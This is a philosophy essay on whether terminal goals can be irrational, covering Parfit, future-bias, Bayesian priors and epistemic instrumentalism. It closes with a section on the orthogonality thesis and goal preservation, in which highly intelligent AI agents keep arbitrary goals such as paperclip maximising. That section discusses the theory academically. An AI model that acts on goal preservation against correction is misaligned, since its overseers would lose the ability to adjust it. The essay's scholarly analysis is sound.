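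As Parfit described him, the Tuesday man will hate the pain when Tuesday comes, so Sobel can criticise his choice too. Michael Smith had tried to criticise it by arguing that the man draws an arbitrary distinction and so has less unified desires. Parfit replied that the distinction is arbitrary only because the day of the week gives nobody a reason to care less about pain, which is already a claim about what is worth caring about. Broome had raised the same difficulty about Maurice's holidays. Sobel's principle avoids this difficulty because it relies on what the man will want on Tuesday, not on whether Tuesdays matter. If Parfit insists that this principle makes a theory no longer subjective, Sobel advises subjectivists to give up the label and keep the theory.

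Shemmer, who also bases reasons on desires, thinks that Sobel has assumed what he needed to prove. Sobel justifies the principle by saying that people who follow it serve their own concerns, but whether people's future concerns should count now is the point in dispute. The fact that the future person will be the same person doesn't settle it. My birthday in ten years will be mine, but that is no reason to celebrate it today. Shemmer also imagines someone who loves ideas but will one day lose interest in them and live only to make money. It seems wrong to say that he must start working now for the success of a life that doesn't attract him.

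Shemmer holds that whether future reasons count in the present depends on how far people are justified in keeping their attitudes to the future stable. This fits how people treat their later selves, but it means that future agony might not always give a person a reason now. Sobel could instead keep a narrower principle that applies only to agony, which he notes would be enough to answer Parfit. But this raises the question of why future agony counts now and a future love of money does not. The obvious answer is that agony is bad, which is Parfit's own view.

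Parfit's position is awkward too, because the reason to avoid agony begins with an attitude that has no justification. He held that a sensation is not bad in itself, that agony is having a sensation one intensely dislikes, and that nobody has a reason to dislike one sensation rather than another. He denied that disliking is a kind of desire, because people can dislike only what they are feeling now, and because a dislike, unlike a desire, cannot be fulfilled. Sobel answers that these points distinguish disliking only from some kinds of desire. Sobel's earlier paper *Pain for Objectivists* (2005) had concluded that nobody had yet found a plausible alternative to desires as the basis for reasons in matters of taste, such as which flavour to choose. If disliking is a desire, the agony argument is a good argument against presentism, but it does not show that anything matters independently of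 what people want at some time.

### Pains that are already over

Parfit's criticism of the Tuesday man assumes that the timing of a pain is not by itself a reason to care less about it. Another of his cases tests this assumption against an attitude that almost everyone has. A patient wakes up in hospital, where surgery is safe but so painful that patients get a drug afterwards to make them forget it. He can't remember whether he has had his operation. The nurse tells him that either he had a ten-hour operation yesterday, the longest ever performed, or he will have a one-hour operation later today. While she goes to check, he hopes he had the long one.

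Most people share this hope, although it means hoping for a life with nine more hours of agony. Philosophers call the attitude future-bias. People are more troubled by a future pain they can't avoid than by one they have already been through, so the attitude isn't just a practical acceptance that nobody can change the past. *Why Future-Bias Isn't Rationally Evaluable* (Phillips, 2021) cites research in which people still preferred pain to be past when they supposed that they could affect the past. They were less consistent about pleasure, and most did not prefer one favourite meal in the future to ten in the past.

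If the timing of a pain is never a reason to care less about it, the hopeful patient is making the same kind of mistake as the Tuesday man. Some philosophers accept this. Dougherty (2015), in *Future-Bias and Practical Reason*, summarises David Brink's arguments, one of which is that future-bias is unstable. While both operations are ahead, the patient would rather have the short one, but once the long one is over, he would rather have had that. The bias is also selective. Brink might prefer a small disgrace in his future to a larger one in his past, and people don't seem to care whether the pains of someone far away are past or future. Brink suspects that evolution explains the bias and that reason does not support it.

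Dougherty adds that future-bias can distort how people trade pleasure and pain for other things. In his example, Victoria is indifferent between five hours of past pain and one hour of future pain, and she discounts past pleasure at the same rate. On Friday she is deciding whether to spend an hour of Saturday sunbathing or mowing the lawn.

| | Pleasure or pain of the hour | Value of a tidy lawn | Total |
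|---|---|---|---|
| Sunbathing, seen from Friday | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Mowing, seen from Friday | −10 | 15 | 5 |
| Sunbathing, once the hour is over | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Mowing, once the hour is over | −2 | 15 | 13 |

She sunbathes for an hour and, as soon as it is over, wishes she had mowed the lawn instead, though she has learned nothing new about either activity. In another example, she decides that her fair share of clearing rubbish from a riverbank is five unpleasant hours. Once she has done them, they seem no worse to her than one hour still to come, so she wonders whether she has done enough. If she kept discounting past hours this way, she wouldn't be satisfied until she had worked for 25 hours.

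Victoria is certainly being silly about the riverbank, but future-bias may not be the reason. She could be glad that her five hours are over and still judge her sacrifice by how large it was when she made it. Dougherty admits that many people are more confident that future-bias is rational than they are in the premises of any argument against it. He hopes that several arguments together will make them less confident that it is rational.

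Phillips thinks that both sides are mistaken, because nobody can have a future-biased preference that is either rational or irrational. Her argument, applied to pain, is roughly this:

1. A preference can be rational or irrational only if the person could represent both options well enough to judge what each is worth to them.
2. To judge how bad a painful experience is, the person has to imagine it from the inside, as happening now.
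3. To prefer it because it is over, the person has to represent it as past.
4. Nobody can represent the same experience as both present and past.
5. Therefore a preference for pain to be past is neither rational nor irrational.

She illustrates the problem with a magician who offers someone a wonderful holiday in their past or a more modest one in their future. If they compare the two lives as wholes, the life with the wonderful holiday seems better, but they are no longer thinking of either holiday as past or future. If they imagine being in the present with the wonderful holiday behind them, they will probably imagine only a pleasant memory. But the magician is offering the holiday itself, which they could have had without remembering it.

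The argument requires a single act of imagination to capture both what an experience was like and the fact that it is past. But someone leaving the dentist can recall what the drilling felt like and also know that it is over, and both thoughts can contribute to his relief. Phillips holds that moving between the two thoughts loses the fact that the experience is past, but it isn't obvious why a preference can't draw on both. She allows that the best response may be to reject one of her premises.

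Accepting her conclusion would solve a problem that Parfit left. Most philosophers think it irrational to choose a worse pain just because it comes later, and the natural explanation is that timing doesn't affect how bad a pain is. But that explanation would also make future-bias irrational. If nobody can assess whether future-bias is rational, philosophers can call impatience irrational without having to say the same about the hospital patient's preference.

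If the timing of pain never matters, nearly everyone is open to rational criticism for caring less about their past pain than their future pain. A defender of the objective view who accepts that it can matter whether a pain is past must explain why it can't matter whether it falls on a Tuesday. One plausible difference is that past pain no longer threatens anyone, while pain next Tuesday does. But this has to be defended as a judgement about what is worth caring about, and people who agree about the man who is indifferent to pain on future Tuesdays disagree about that judgement.

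### Whether a worthless goal is stupid

Even if the objective view is true and some goals are worthless, it may not be right to call everyone who has such a goal irrational. Parfit noticed that "irrational" is ordinarily an extreme charge, like "wicked", and that milder criticism is possible. For brevity, he used the term for any desire open to rational criticism, and he treated irrationality as a matter of degree. In his sense, a completely irrational desire gives the person no direct reason to act, though it can give one indirectly. For example, a claustrophobic man who knows he is safe in a lift may have an irrational desire to get out, but he hates being there, which is a good reason to leave.

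The American philosopher T. M. Scanlon used "irrational" much more narrowly in *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998). For him, people are irrational in the clearest sense when they fail to respond to what they themselves judge to be reasons. Dora is irrational in this sense if she thinks the cold is a conclusive reason to wear her coat and then goes out without it. The Tuesday man isn't, because he sees no reason to avoid pain on a future Tuesday. Scanlon can say the man is badly wrong about his reasons, but he would not call that mistake irrational.

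Much of the disagreement between Parfit and Scanlon is about the word "irrational". Both reject the Humean claim that terminal goals are beyond criticism, and both could say that the Tuesday man has a reason he fails to see. But Parfit's standard counts more people as irrational. Both standards apply to someone who pursues a goal he judges worthless, but only Parfit's applies to someone like the Tuesday man if he sincerely believes his goal is worthwhile.

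"Stupid" doesn't match either usage exactly. When Nina saw artificial snow and concluded that it was cold, her belief was false but not stupid, because she reasoned as well as anyone could from the evidence she had. People can also be wrong about what is worth wanting without being stupid. Parfit mentions codes of honour that demand duels, and suggests that even people who believe in such a code may have no reason to fight them. A young officer whose family, teachers and friends all revered duelling might want this kind of honour for its own sake. If the objective view is right, his goal may be worthless, but it would be harsh to call him stupid for having it. It would be less harsh if he had watched several friends die over trivial insults and never wondered whether honour was worth it.

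By this standard, the Tuesday man's terminal goal is one of the best candidates for a stupid one. He has been in agony, he knows what Tuesdays are, and he needs no further information to see that the day of the week has nothing to do with how much agony matters. But the goal is stupid only if he is able to see this. If something about his mind prevents him from grasping why pain on a Tuesday matters, he is more like someone who can't see a colour than someone who isn't paying attention.

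The charge may also not apply to the people whose goals seem worst. Parfit thought that someone with no concern for others was deplorable but perhaps not irrational. In 1984 he left open whether reason requires people to care about other people's needs. A defender of the objective view could therefore condemn the coherent Caligula's goal as evil without settling whether it is stupid.

### How anyone could know what is worth wanting

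A critic who calls someone stupid for missing a truth about what is worth wanting must assume that people can know such truths. Street challenged this assumption in "A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value" (2006). She started from the claim that natural selection has strongly influenced what people value. People who cared about staying alive and looking after their children left more descendants than people who didn't, which helps explain why nearly everyone now thinks these things are worth wanting. She then asked how this influence is related to truths about value that don't depend on anyone's attitudes.

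If evolution shaped people's values without any relation to the truth about value, it would be a remarkable coincidence for it to have led them to that truth. Street compared relying on evolution to setting out for Bermuda and letting the wind and tides steer the boat. Evolution might instead have favoured people who could recognise the truth about value. Street thought it was a simpler and better explanation that people who cared for their children had more surviving descendants because their care helped the children survive, whether or not children are worth caring for. She concluded that value depends on the attitudes of those who value things. On her view there is no coincidence to explain, because evolution shaped the attitudes and the attitudes determine what is valuable.

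Street's argument applies to agony. Animals that didn't mind being burned or bitten would probably not have survived long, so humans would hate pain and think it worth avoiding even if there were no independent truth about its badness. A defender of the objective view can't simply point out that agony seems obviously bad, because Street has offered an explanation of why it would seem that way in any case.

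Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer replied by looking for a belief about value that evolution would not have favoured. They chose the nineteenth-century English philosopher Henry Sidgwick's principle that each person ought to regard the good of anyone else as much as their own. Someone who fully lived by this principle would give no special weight to their own survival or to their relatives, and so would probably leave fewer descendants. Street's explanation doesn't seem to fit such a principle. De Lazari-Radek and Singer suggest that people reached it through a general ability to reason. Evolution could have favoured that ability because it was useful, even if it also led people to some conclusions that weren't useful.

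This is a good reply if reasoning produced the principle. Street could answer that it came from a taste for consistency and from extending a sympathy that first evolved for relatives and companions. The principle also leaves open what anyone's good consists in. To conclude from it that a stranger's agony matters, people must also believe that agony is bad for the person who suffers it, and Street can explain that belief in the same way as before. Lazari-Radek and Singer hold that people know pain is bad from having felt it. But everyone who has felt pain also has the inherited aversion to it, so it is difficult to tell whether they have learned from experience that pain is bad or only want it to stop.

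## Whether the standards for belief also rest on something unjudged

Anyone can check Carl's belief that it is warm by looking at the snow, but philosophers have no agreed way to check what is worth wanting. The Humean view owes much of its appeal to this contrast. The contrast is weaker if evidence supports a belief only in combination with assumptions that nobody can judge, or if evidence gives reasons only to people who want the truth. A Humean would then have to explain why Carl's belief is more open to criticism than Caligula's love of torture, or accept that it is not.

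### Priors as starting points

Bayes' theorem leaves the choice of a prior open. Subjective Bayesians accept any prior that is coherent, which usually means it obeys the rules of probability. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* reports that the most common worry about this view is that anything goes. For instance, a subjective Bayesian could not fault Carl if his prior was extreme enough to outweigh the snow. His prior would then resemble a terminal goal, because it would help settle what he should conclude without having to pass any test except coherence.

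Subjective Bayesians often reply that priors matter less as evidence accumulates. Suppose Ruth and Tom want to know the bias (the chance of landing heads) of the coin that Tom consulted about the weather. Each spreads their credence over every bias from 0 to 1. Statisticians often describe such a spread with a Beta distribution, written Beta(a, b), which weights each possible bias x in proportion to x^(a−1) × (1 − x)^(b−1). Ruth's prior is Beta(1, 1), which weights every bias equally. Tom's is Beta(50, 1), which Ruth would reach after seeing 49 heads in a row. He is more than 99 per cent confident that the bias is above 0.9.

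By Bayes' theorem, seeing h heads and t tails turns Beta(a, b) into Beta(a + h, b + t). The mean of the new distribution is also the person's credence that the next toss will land heads:

mean = (a + h) ÷ (a + b + h + t)

After 30 heads in 100 tosses, Ruth's mean is 31/102, or about 0.30, and Tom's is 80/151, or about 0.53. After 3,000 heads in 10,000 tosses, their means are 3,001/10,002 and 3,050/10,051, both about 0.30. Compared with Ruth's prior, Tom's is equivalent to 49 extra heads, which affect the mean much less after 10,000 tosses than after 100.

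Nina and Carl watch the same tosses. Nina starts out certain that the coin is fair. Carl expects the side that has come up less often, like a gambler who thinks it is due. His credence in heads on the next toss is (t + 1) ÷ (h + t + 2), which is Ruth's formula with h and t swapped.

| Person | Credence in heads before any tosses | After 30 heads in 100 | After 3,000 heads in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
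| Ruth | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Tom | 0.98 | 0.53 | 0.30 |
| Nina | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Carl | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.70 |

All four are coherent. Nina can't learn from the tosses because she gave a bias of 0.3 a prior of zero. Bayes' theorem updates a prior by multiplying it, so hers stays at zero however many tosses she sees. Carl responds to the tosses in the wrong direction. The more often he has seen a result, the less he expects it, so philosophers call his prior counter-inductive.

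### When opinions merge

In 1962 the mathematicians David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved a condition under which coherent people should expect to end up agreeing. *Information and Learning in Economic Theory* (2022) presents their theorem in terms of the distance between two people's opinions, which is the largest difference between their credences in any one event. Ruth's opinion is "absolutely continuous" with respect to Tom's if she gives zero credence to every event to which he gives zero. If so, Ruth must be certain that the distance between their opinions will shrink towards zero as they see more of the same evidence. *Merging and testing opinions* (2014) shows that this convergence, called merging, is essentially impossible without absolute continuity.

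Ruth and Tom satisfy the condition in both directions, because each gives some credence to every range of biases. Ruth and Nina don't. Nina is certain that the proportion of heads will approach exactly one half in the long run. Ruth gives this zero credence, because she spreads her credence evenly over infinitely many possible biases and one half is only one of them. Ruth and Carl don't satisfy the condition either, though this is less obvious because Carl gives some credence to every particular series of tosses, however long. He expects every imbalance to correct itself, so he too starts out certain that the proportion will approach one half.

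A rule against giving zero credence to anything one might see is therefore too weak, since Carl would pass it. A stricter rule, called regularity, forbids zero credence in any logically consistent claim. Ruth breaks this rule because she gives zero credence to the claim that the coin is exactly fair, yet her prior seems sensible. Some philosophers would keep the rule by letting her give that claim an infinitesimal credence, which is above zero but smaller than any positive real number.

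Even when the condition holds, the theorem shows only that Ruth must be certain that merging will happen, which doesn't guarantee that it will. *Asymptotic uniqueness in long-term prediction* (2023) similarly notes that the result, on its Bayesian interpretation, concerns only a Bayesian's own beliefs. The philosopher Gordon Belot has argued that theorems of this kind are too strong, because they require people to be fully confident of being good at something they typically aren't good at. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Bayesian Epistemology* describes his objection as a charge of arrogance.

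Convergence can also be very slow. Tom needs about 3,400 tosses to come within 0.01 of Ruth. Someone who started with Beta(50,000, 1) would still give heads a credence of 0.88 after 10,000 tosses, and few everyday questions come with that much evidence. Shaffer (2008), in *Bayesianism, Convergence and Social Epistemology*, objects that people in real scientific communities often differ in their beliefs in important ways. He thinks this has dire implications for anyone who relies on convergence to defend the subjective view. Nielsen and Stewart, in *Persistent Disagreement and Polarization in a Bayesian Setting*, show that the beliefs of ideally rational people can move further apart even when they share an infinite stream of evidence. Ruth and Carl, for example, agree at the start, but the same tosses take her to 0.30 and him to 0.70.

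But evidence has no comparable effect on a utility function. If Anna and Ben watched the weather together for 10,000 days, they would probably agree about how often it was cold, but Anna would still want to be warm and Ben to cool down. Their observations would change their credences, and therefore the expected utility of wearing a coat, but not the utilities of being warm or cold. People do come to want new things for their own sake after new experiences, but Bayes' theorem gives no rule for when they should. Smith hoped that people who reasoned well would converge on the same desires, but no theorem like Blackwell and Dubins's supports him.

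Tom's prior therefore differs from a terminal goal, because enough evidence will almost cancel its influence. Nina's and Carl's priors are much more like terminal goals. A Humean who wants to call Carl's expectations stupid needs a standard for priors that goes beyond coherence.

### Whether some priors are better than others

Subjective Bayesians can respond that coherence is like logical consistency. Logic determines what follows from premises but not which premises to accept, and nobody considers this a defect. The comparison is reasonable, but it doesn't show that all premises are equally good. Geologists and doctors have many reasons for accepting some premises over others. Likewise, Bayes' theorem doesn't specify which priors to start with, and decision theory doesn't specify which utilities to have, so other standards could still apply to both.

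Objective Bayesians propose such a standard. They think a prior should be unbiased as well as coherent, and many of them accept the principle of indifference, which says that people should give two claims equal credence if their evidence supports neither more than the other. For example, someone who knows only that a die has six symmetrical faces should give each face a credence of 1/6, whereas subjective Bayesians permit this but don't require it. If the principle is right, Tom shouldn't start with a credence of 0.98 in heads unless his evidence supports heads over tails.

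The principle implies conflicting credences when the possibilities can be divided up in different ways. Suppose someone knows only that the sides of a square are between 1 and 4 centimetres long. Giving equal credence to equal ranges of length implies a credence of 1/3 that the sides are between 1 and 2 centimetres. But the square's area could be anywhere from 1 to 16 square centimetres, and sides between 1 and 2 centimetres give an area between 1 and 4. Giving equal credence to equal ranges of area therefore implies a credence of 3/15, or 1/5, in the same claim.

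The coin raises this problem too. Ruth learns from the tosses because she spread her credence evenly over the possible biases. If she had instead treated every series of heads and tails as equally likely, which also sounds unbiased, she would have been in Nina's position. She would think 100 heads in a row as likely as 99 heads followed by a tail, so after 99 heads she would still give heads a credence of one half.

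Harold Jeffreys and Edwin Jaynes looked for priors that don't change when someone describes the same quantity in different units or coordinates. Their approach gives a credence of 1/2 for the square, because the length of the sides doubles from 1 to 2 centimetres and doubles again from 2 to 4. Rudolf Carnap looked for symmetries in the language people use to describe the world, but this makes the right prior depend on the choice of language. Roger White defends the principle of indifference. He argues that the evidence can't be neutral both between equal ranges of length and between equal ranges of area, so anyone who gets conflicting advice from the principle has already misjudged the evidence. He may be right, but people then need some way to tell which judgement is wrong.

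Another proposal is to judge priors by where they lead. A prior should, if possible, let people correct themselves, so that if they keep getting evidence, their credence in whichever possibility under consideration is true eventually becomes high and stays high. If the coin's bias might be around 0.3, Ruth and Tom pass this test, but Nina and Carl fail it. This explains what is wrong with Carl without requiring everyone to start with the same prior. However, the test doesn't limit how long the correction may take, so on its own it gives no grounds for criticising someone who will reach the truth only after a million tosses.

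After 100 tosses, Ruth and Tom have seen the same evidence and still disagree. Philosophers dispute whether both could be reasonable. Permissivists say that the same evidence can allow more than one response to a question, and their opponents say that it always allows exactly one, a claim known as uniqueness. White, who defends uniqueness, has argued that if the evidence allowed a juror either to believe or to disbelieve that the defendant was guilty, she might as well take a pill that gave her one of these opinions at random. "Evidence Can Be Permissive", by the American philosopher Thomas Kelly, is a reply to White.

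A permissivist can answer that the juror has her own way of weighing testimony, which supports one verdict, while the pill might give her the other. The two verdicts therefore don't seem equally good to her. This answer helps if her way of weighing testimony is reasonable, but it doesn't explain why she should trust it over an equally reasonable alternative.

Permissivists can still reject some priors. Objective Bayesians want standards beyond coherence but needn't accept uniqueness, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that Carnap and Jaynes were not committed to it. Someone could therefore allow both Ruth's and Tom's credences and still condemn Carl's. Defenders of the objective view of goals can similarly say that many different lives may be worth wanting even if a life devoted to torture isn't.

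One argument for permissivism relies on what people want from their beliefs. William James observed that believing truths and avoiding errors are different aims, and that someone who believed nothing would avoid every error. Given the same evidence, a bold person might then believe a claim while a cautious person suspends judgement, and both could be reasonable given how much they care about each aim. If people's aims can affect what the evidence allows them to believe, perhaps evidence gives no reasons to someone who has neither aim.

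### Whether evidence matters to people who don't want the truth

Epistemic instrumentalists accept that conclusion. In *Instrumental reasons for belief*, Steglich-Petersen and Skipper describe this as the view that people have epistemic reason to believe something insofar as believing it would promote certain goals, such as believing what is true and avoiding what is false. Nathaniel Sharadin presents it as an explanation of why evidence matters. On this account, Ruth should believe that it is cold because she wants to know about the weather and following the evidence is a good way to find out. The standards for belief would then be a special case of the standards for choosing means.

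Kelly argued against this view in 2003. *Against Epistemic Teleology, Pt. 1* (2011), a seminar handout, lists several of his counterexamples. In one, he hasn't seen a film and doesn't want to know how it ends. If he overhears two people leaving the cinema and discussing the hero's death, he has good reason to believe that the hero dies, although believing it would defeat his only goal in the matter. Kelly also had no interest in whether Bertrand Russell was right-handed or Hubert Humphrey was an only child, but evidence could still give him reason to believe one thing or the other.

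An instrumentalist could say that he does want the truth about the film but wants the suspense more. That is believable about the film, but no stronger wish competes with an interest in Humphrey's family, so it is hard to see why anyone should think he has an interest he doesn't notice. The instrumentalist could also say that true beliefs about Humphrey might help him reach the truth about something he does care about. That might happen, but Kelly denied that it always does, and the evidence would support the belief just as strongly if it never did.

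Another reply is that belief by its nature aims at truth, so anyone with a belief about Humphrey has that aim. Kelly thought this was like arguing that because hearts aim to pump blood, anyone with a heart has the goal of pumping blood. The reply also doesn't apply to people who have seen the evidence but haven't yet formed a belief. Even if belief does aim at truth, it is unclear why people should always care about that aim. *The Game of Belief* notes that correct beliefs can be useless, such as a belief about how often the letter "e" appears in an article, or even harmful. Enoch objected to the constitutive view by asking why anyone should care about being a good agent, and the same question can be asked about being a good believer.

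Instrumentalists could instead measure beliefs against the goal of truth, whether or not the believer has that goal. Kelly replied that this gives up the claim that following the evidence serves one's own goals, though the view may still be a reasonable account of evidence. Stephen Grimm understands Ernest Sosa to propose something similar: critics can judge how well beliefs serve a field's aims without endorsing those aims, just as people can judge a burglar's skill without approving of burglary. Grimm objects that calling a belief unjustified seems to reproach the person who holds it, not merely rate the performance. *Epistemic instrumentalism and the problem of epistemic blame* (Dyke, 2024) likewise argues that warranted blame for beliefs challenges most forms of instrumentalism.

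The handout raises a more basic difficulty for instrumentalists. Instrumental rationality in its usual modern sense concerns which means to intend, and a belief isn't an intention. If Tom wants to know the weather, instrumental rationality gives him a reason to open his curtains, but it doesn't determine what he should conclude when he sees snow. Kelly held that good theoretical reasoning involves responding to both instrumental and epistemic reasons. A person needs goals to decide which questions are worth investigating, and evidence to answer them.

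The film case relies on the judgement that someone who doesn't want the truth still has reason to believe it. *Normativity in cases of epistemic indifference* reports two studies of how people without philosophical training judge such cases. The participants generally sided with Kelly, but a significant number had trouble accepting the cases as he constructed them. They may have doubted that anybody could be so indifferent, and if so, their answers are weaker evidence about what such a person has reason to believe.

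Cowie (2014), in *In defence of instrumentalism about epistemic normativity*, concedes that the traditional arguments for instrumentalism don't persuade its opponents, and offers a new one. Following the evidence is useful because it helps people find food, avoid cliffs and catch trains. Cowie argues that if people's reasons to follow the evidence didn't come from this usefulness, it would be an embarrassing coincidence that they had reason to form beliefs in the way that served them so well. He says only instrumentalists can avoid this coincidence.

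Cowie's opponents can reply that truth explains both facts. Evidence gives people reason to believe something because it indicates what is true, and true beliefs are useful because people who have them know what their actions will achieve. Cowie considers such responses inadequate, and his opponents still have to explain why an indication of truth should be a reason at all. But the match between usefulness and evidence is also imperfect, as Clifford's insured shipowner shows. An instrumentalist can say that the habit of following evidence usually serves people well, but this doesn't explain why the owner had reason to follow it when it served none of his goals.

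### Cuneo's argument from parity

If Kelly is right, people have reasons for belief that don't depend on their goals. Cuneo (2007), in *The normative web*, uses such reasons to defend morality. His main argument is that if moral facts don't exist, then facts about reasons for belief don't exist either; that facts about reasons for belief do exist; and that moral facts therefore exist too. Applied to terminal goals, and with a more cautious conclusion, the reasoning runs as follows:

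1. Humeans distrust reasons to want things that would apply to people whatever their goals, because such reasons seem to have authority that no goal gives them and are hard to fit into a scientific picture of the world.
2. Reasons for belief that applied to people whatever their goals would have the same features.
3. So if these features rule out goal-independent reasons to want things, they also rule out goal-independent reasons for belief.
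4. But there are goal-independent reasons for belief, such as the film-lover's reason to believe that the hero dies.
5. Therefore these features don't rule out goal-independent reasons to want things.

This would remove an objection to such reasons without showing that there are any. A critic would still have to show that suffering is not worth pursuing to establish that Caligula is mistaken. Cuneo draws a stronger conclusion from a stronger first premise, that reasons for belief could not exist without moral facts. A similarity between the two is not obviously enough to establish that premise. Rutten (2010), in *On Cuneo's Defence of the Parity Premise*, finds Cuneo's case for it intriguing but inadequate.

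Disagreement does not clearly distinguish the two kinds of reason. People usually agree about snow and argue about what is worth wanting, but they also disagree deeply about human nature and about whether religious beliefs are credible. According to the Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews review of *The Normative Web*, Cuneo argues that moral questions and questions about belief are so closely connected that it would be surprising if deep disagreement affected only one of them. The case of Ruth and Carl shows that such disagreement can survive any amount of shared evidence, though few real people reason like Carl.

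A Humean can reject the fourth step by accepting instrumentalism. The film-lover would then have no reason to believe the spoiler, even though it is evidence of how the film ends. This keeps the Humean view consistent, but it weakens the criticism of Carl. If he didn't care about the weather and nothing he wanted depended on it, he would have no reason to change his belief, even though it went against the evidence. A more radical Humean could deny that there are any reasons for belief. That might be true, but nobody who accepted it could consistently say that its opponents had reason to agree.

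Chris Heathwood proposed a way out that requires giving up less, which *Defending the Moral\Epistemic Parity* discusses and rejects. He used a test from Moore. Someone who knows that an action would produce the most pleasure can still sensibly ask whether it would be good, which suggests that being good is not the same as producing pleasure. But if she knows that her evidence makes it overwhelmingly probable that it is cold, it is much less clear that she can sensibly ask whether it is reasonable to believe that it is cold. Perhaps calling a belief reasonable just means that it is probable on the evidence. Reasons for belief would then be ordinary facts about probability, while goal-independent reasons to want things would remain mysterious.

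This works only if there is a fact about what the evidence makes probable. If subjective Bayesians are right, then after 30 heads in 100 tosses, the probability of heads on the next toss is 0.30 relative to Ruth's prior and 0.70 relative to Carl's, and neither prior is mistaken. A Humean who follows Heathwood therefore needs some version of objective Bayesianism, or at least a standard that excludes Carl's prior. But that standard would apply to Carl whatever he believed at the start, so a Humean who accepts it can't reject a standard for terminal goals merely because it doesn't come from the agent's own starting point.

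The Humean could instead appeal to Hume's claim that passions, unlike beliefs, don't represent anything. Truth is a standard for beliefs because they can be false, and terminal goals have no similar standard. This difference is real, but Ruth and Tom were both right about the cold, so truth isn't the standard that distinguishes them. The Humean still has to explain why evidence should matter to someone who doesn't care whether his beliefs are true.

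The film-lover's case is the clearest way to choose between these replies. Suppose he admits that what he overheard makes the hero's death almost certain but, because he prefers it that way, still believes that the hero survives. If he isn't making a mistake, instrumentalism is probably right and the Humean can treat beliefs and goals alike. If he is, the Humean has to find a difference between his case and Caligula's that doesn't already assume that terminal goals are beyond criticism.

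## Whether a highly intelligent agent could keep an absurd goal

Someone who calls Miles's stamp-collecting machine stupid may mean that stamps aren't worth wanting, or may simply doubt that anything so capable could go on wanting them. Miles's explanation, that people judge stamp collecting as a means to human goals, doesn't answer that doubt. Three claims are easy to confuse here:

- the Humean view, that terminal goals as such are neither rational nor irrational;
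- the orthogonality thesis, that an agent of almost any intelligence could have almost any terminal goal;
- goal preservation, the tendency of intelligent agents to keep whatever terminal goals they have.

None of these claims implies either of the others. Suppose that minds have to learn in a way that makes every highly intelligent mind kind, and that kind minds always stay kind. Goal preservation would then be true and the orthogonality thesis false. The Humean view could still be true, since a fact about learning wouldn't make cruelty irrational. Now suppose that highly intelligent beings could want anything, but that their terminal goals drifted from year to year, as tastes in food do. The orthogonality thesis would be true and goal preservation false. The Humean view could again be true, since these beings could lose a goal without finding fault with it. Finally, suppose that intelligent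 beings could want anything and never changed their goals, and that one of them was the man who doesn't care about pain on future Tuesdays. If Parfit is right about him, the Humean view is false even though the other two claims are true.

### The orthogonality thesis

In *The Superintelligent Will*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) pictured intelligence and terminal goals as the two axes of a graph on which every point is a possible agent. One agent might want only to count the grains of sand on Boracay, another to calculate the decimals of pi for ever, and another to make as many paperclips as possible. The paperclip maximiser has become the standard example, and Miles's machine is similar. As he describes it, the machine predicts how many stamps it would get from every series of messages it could send over the internet, then sends the series with the highest prediction.

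Bostrom qualified the thesis in several ways. A very simple mind might have no room for very complicated goals. A goal might have to be built into the way an agent makes decisions before it counts as the agent's own. A mind that urgently wanted to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long. He also claimed only that the combinations of intelligence and goals are logically possible, not that anyone could easily build such agents.

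By "intelligence" Bostrom meant skill at prediction, planning and reasoning about means. He took no position on whether Parfit's man who doesn't care about pain on future Tuesdays is irrational, because the man could plan very well either way. The orthogonality thesis therefore doesn't support the Humean view that terminal goals can't be stupid.

Bostrom discusses Hume only for the claim that beliefs can't move anyone to act without a desire. If this is true, it answers the objection that a very intelligent agent would learn truths that changed what it wanted. But he says the thesis doesn't depend on Hume's claim. Even if some beliefs can move an agent by themselves, a strong enough desire might outweigh them, or a highly intelligent agent might never acquire those beliefs. Someone might also build a system so alien that it had nothing much like beliefs or desires.

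*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) presents the thesis as a warning that training a very capable system does not guarantee that it will care about human welfare or the objective good. That follows if other goals are possible, but it doesn't follow that a capable system is likely to have an absurd goal. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that switching between the two claims exaggerates the chance of hostile AI. Bostrom adds that a machine that valued only the decimals of pi would probably be easier to build than one that valued human welfare. He may be right, but the orthogonality thesis is not evidence for that claim.

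### Arguments that almost any goal is possible

Stuart Armstrong, in *General Purpose Intelligence*, concedes that the thesis is false if taken literally. An agent that wanted to be much less capable would not stay intelligent, and one that needed twenty years to check what its goal was could hardly function. He defends the narrower claim that highly intelligent agents can exist with more or less any goal that is simple enough to use and does not refer to the agent's own intelligence.

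Armstrong begins with AIXI, a mathematical model of an ideal agent that maximises whatever reward its designer specifies. No computer could carry out all its calculations, but computable approximations exist, and they work as well for one reward as for another. He then imagines asking an agent with unlimited resources to design a machine that could exist in the real world and would pursue some goal G. Anyone who thinks that no efficient machine could have goal G must say that even this agent would fail. They must also say that a human society would fail, even with a million years, huge resources and a powerful motive, such as a threat of destruction if it didn't succeed.

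If high intelligence were incompatible with a goal like making paperclips, no amount of time or effort could produce a highly intelligent agent with that goal. That is hard to believe, but this doesn't prove that such an agent is possible. The example of AIXI also assumes that maximising a reward amounts to wanting something for its own sake.

Armstrong argues that machines about as intelligent as people could have very different goals, since human goals range from those of saints to those of serial killers. People will pursue an even wider range of instrumental goals, especially at gunpoint. He proposes combining the gunman and the victim in one machine. A simple part would check whether the clever part was pushing buttons in the right order and punish it if not. The machine as a whole would then push buttons very intelligently. A critic could object that the clever part wants only to avoid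 punishment, so nothing intelligent in the machine wants to push buttons for its own sake. Armstrong expects that a clever part resembling a human would soon adopt the goal as its own, as hostages sometimes side with their captors.

His argument about superhuman machines avoids this difficulty. Suppose engineers could build an oracle, a superintelligent system that accurately predicts the likely results of different decisions. They could connect it to a machine of human intelligence that wanted only paperclips. The machine would ask the oracle which action would produce the most paperclips and then take that action, so the combined system would be a superintelligent paperclip maximiser. Anyone who thinks this is impossible must deny that an oracle could be built, even though every superintelligent agent has to make such predictions for its own use. An opponent could reply that a truly intelligent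 oracle would understand what its answers were for and refuse to give them. But the opponent would then have to show that every possible oracle would care enough to refuse, which is very close to the claim in dispute.

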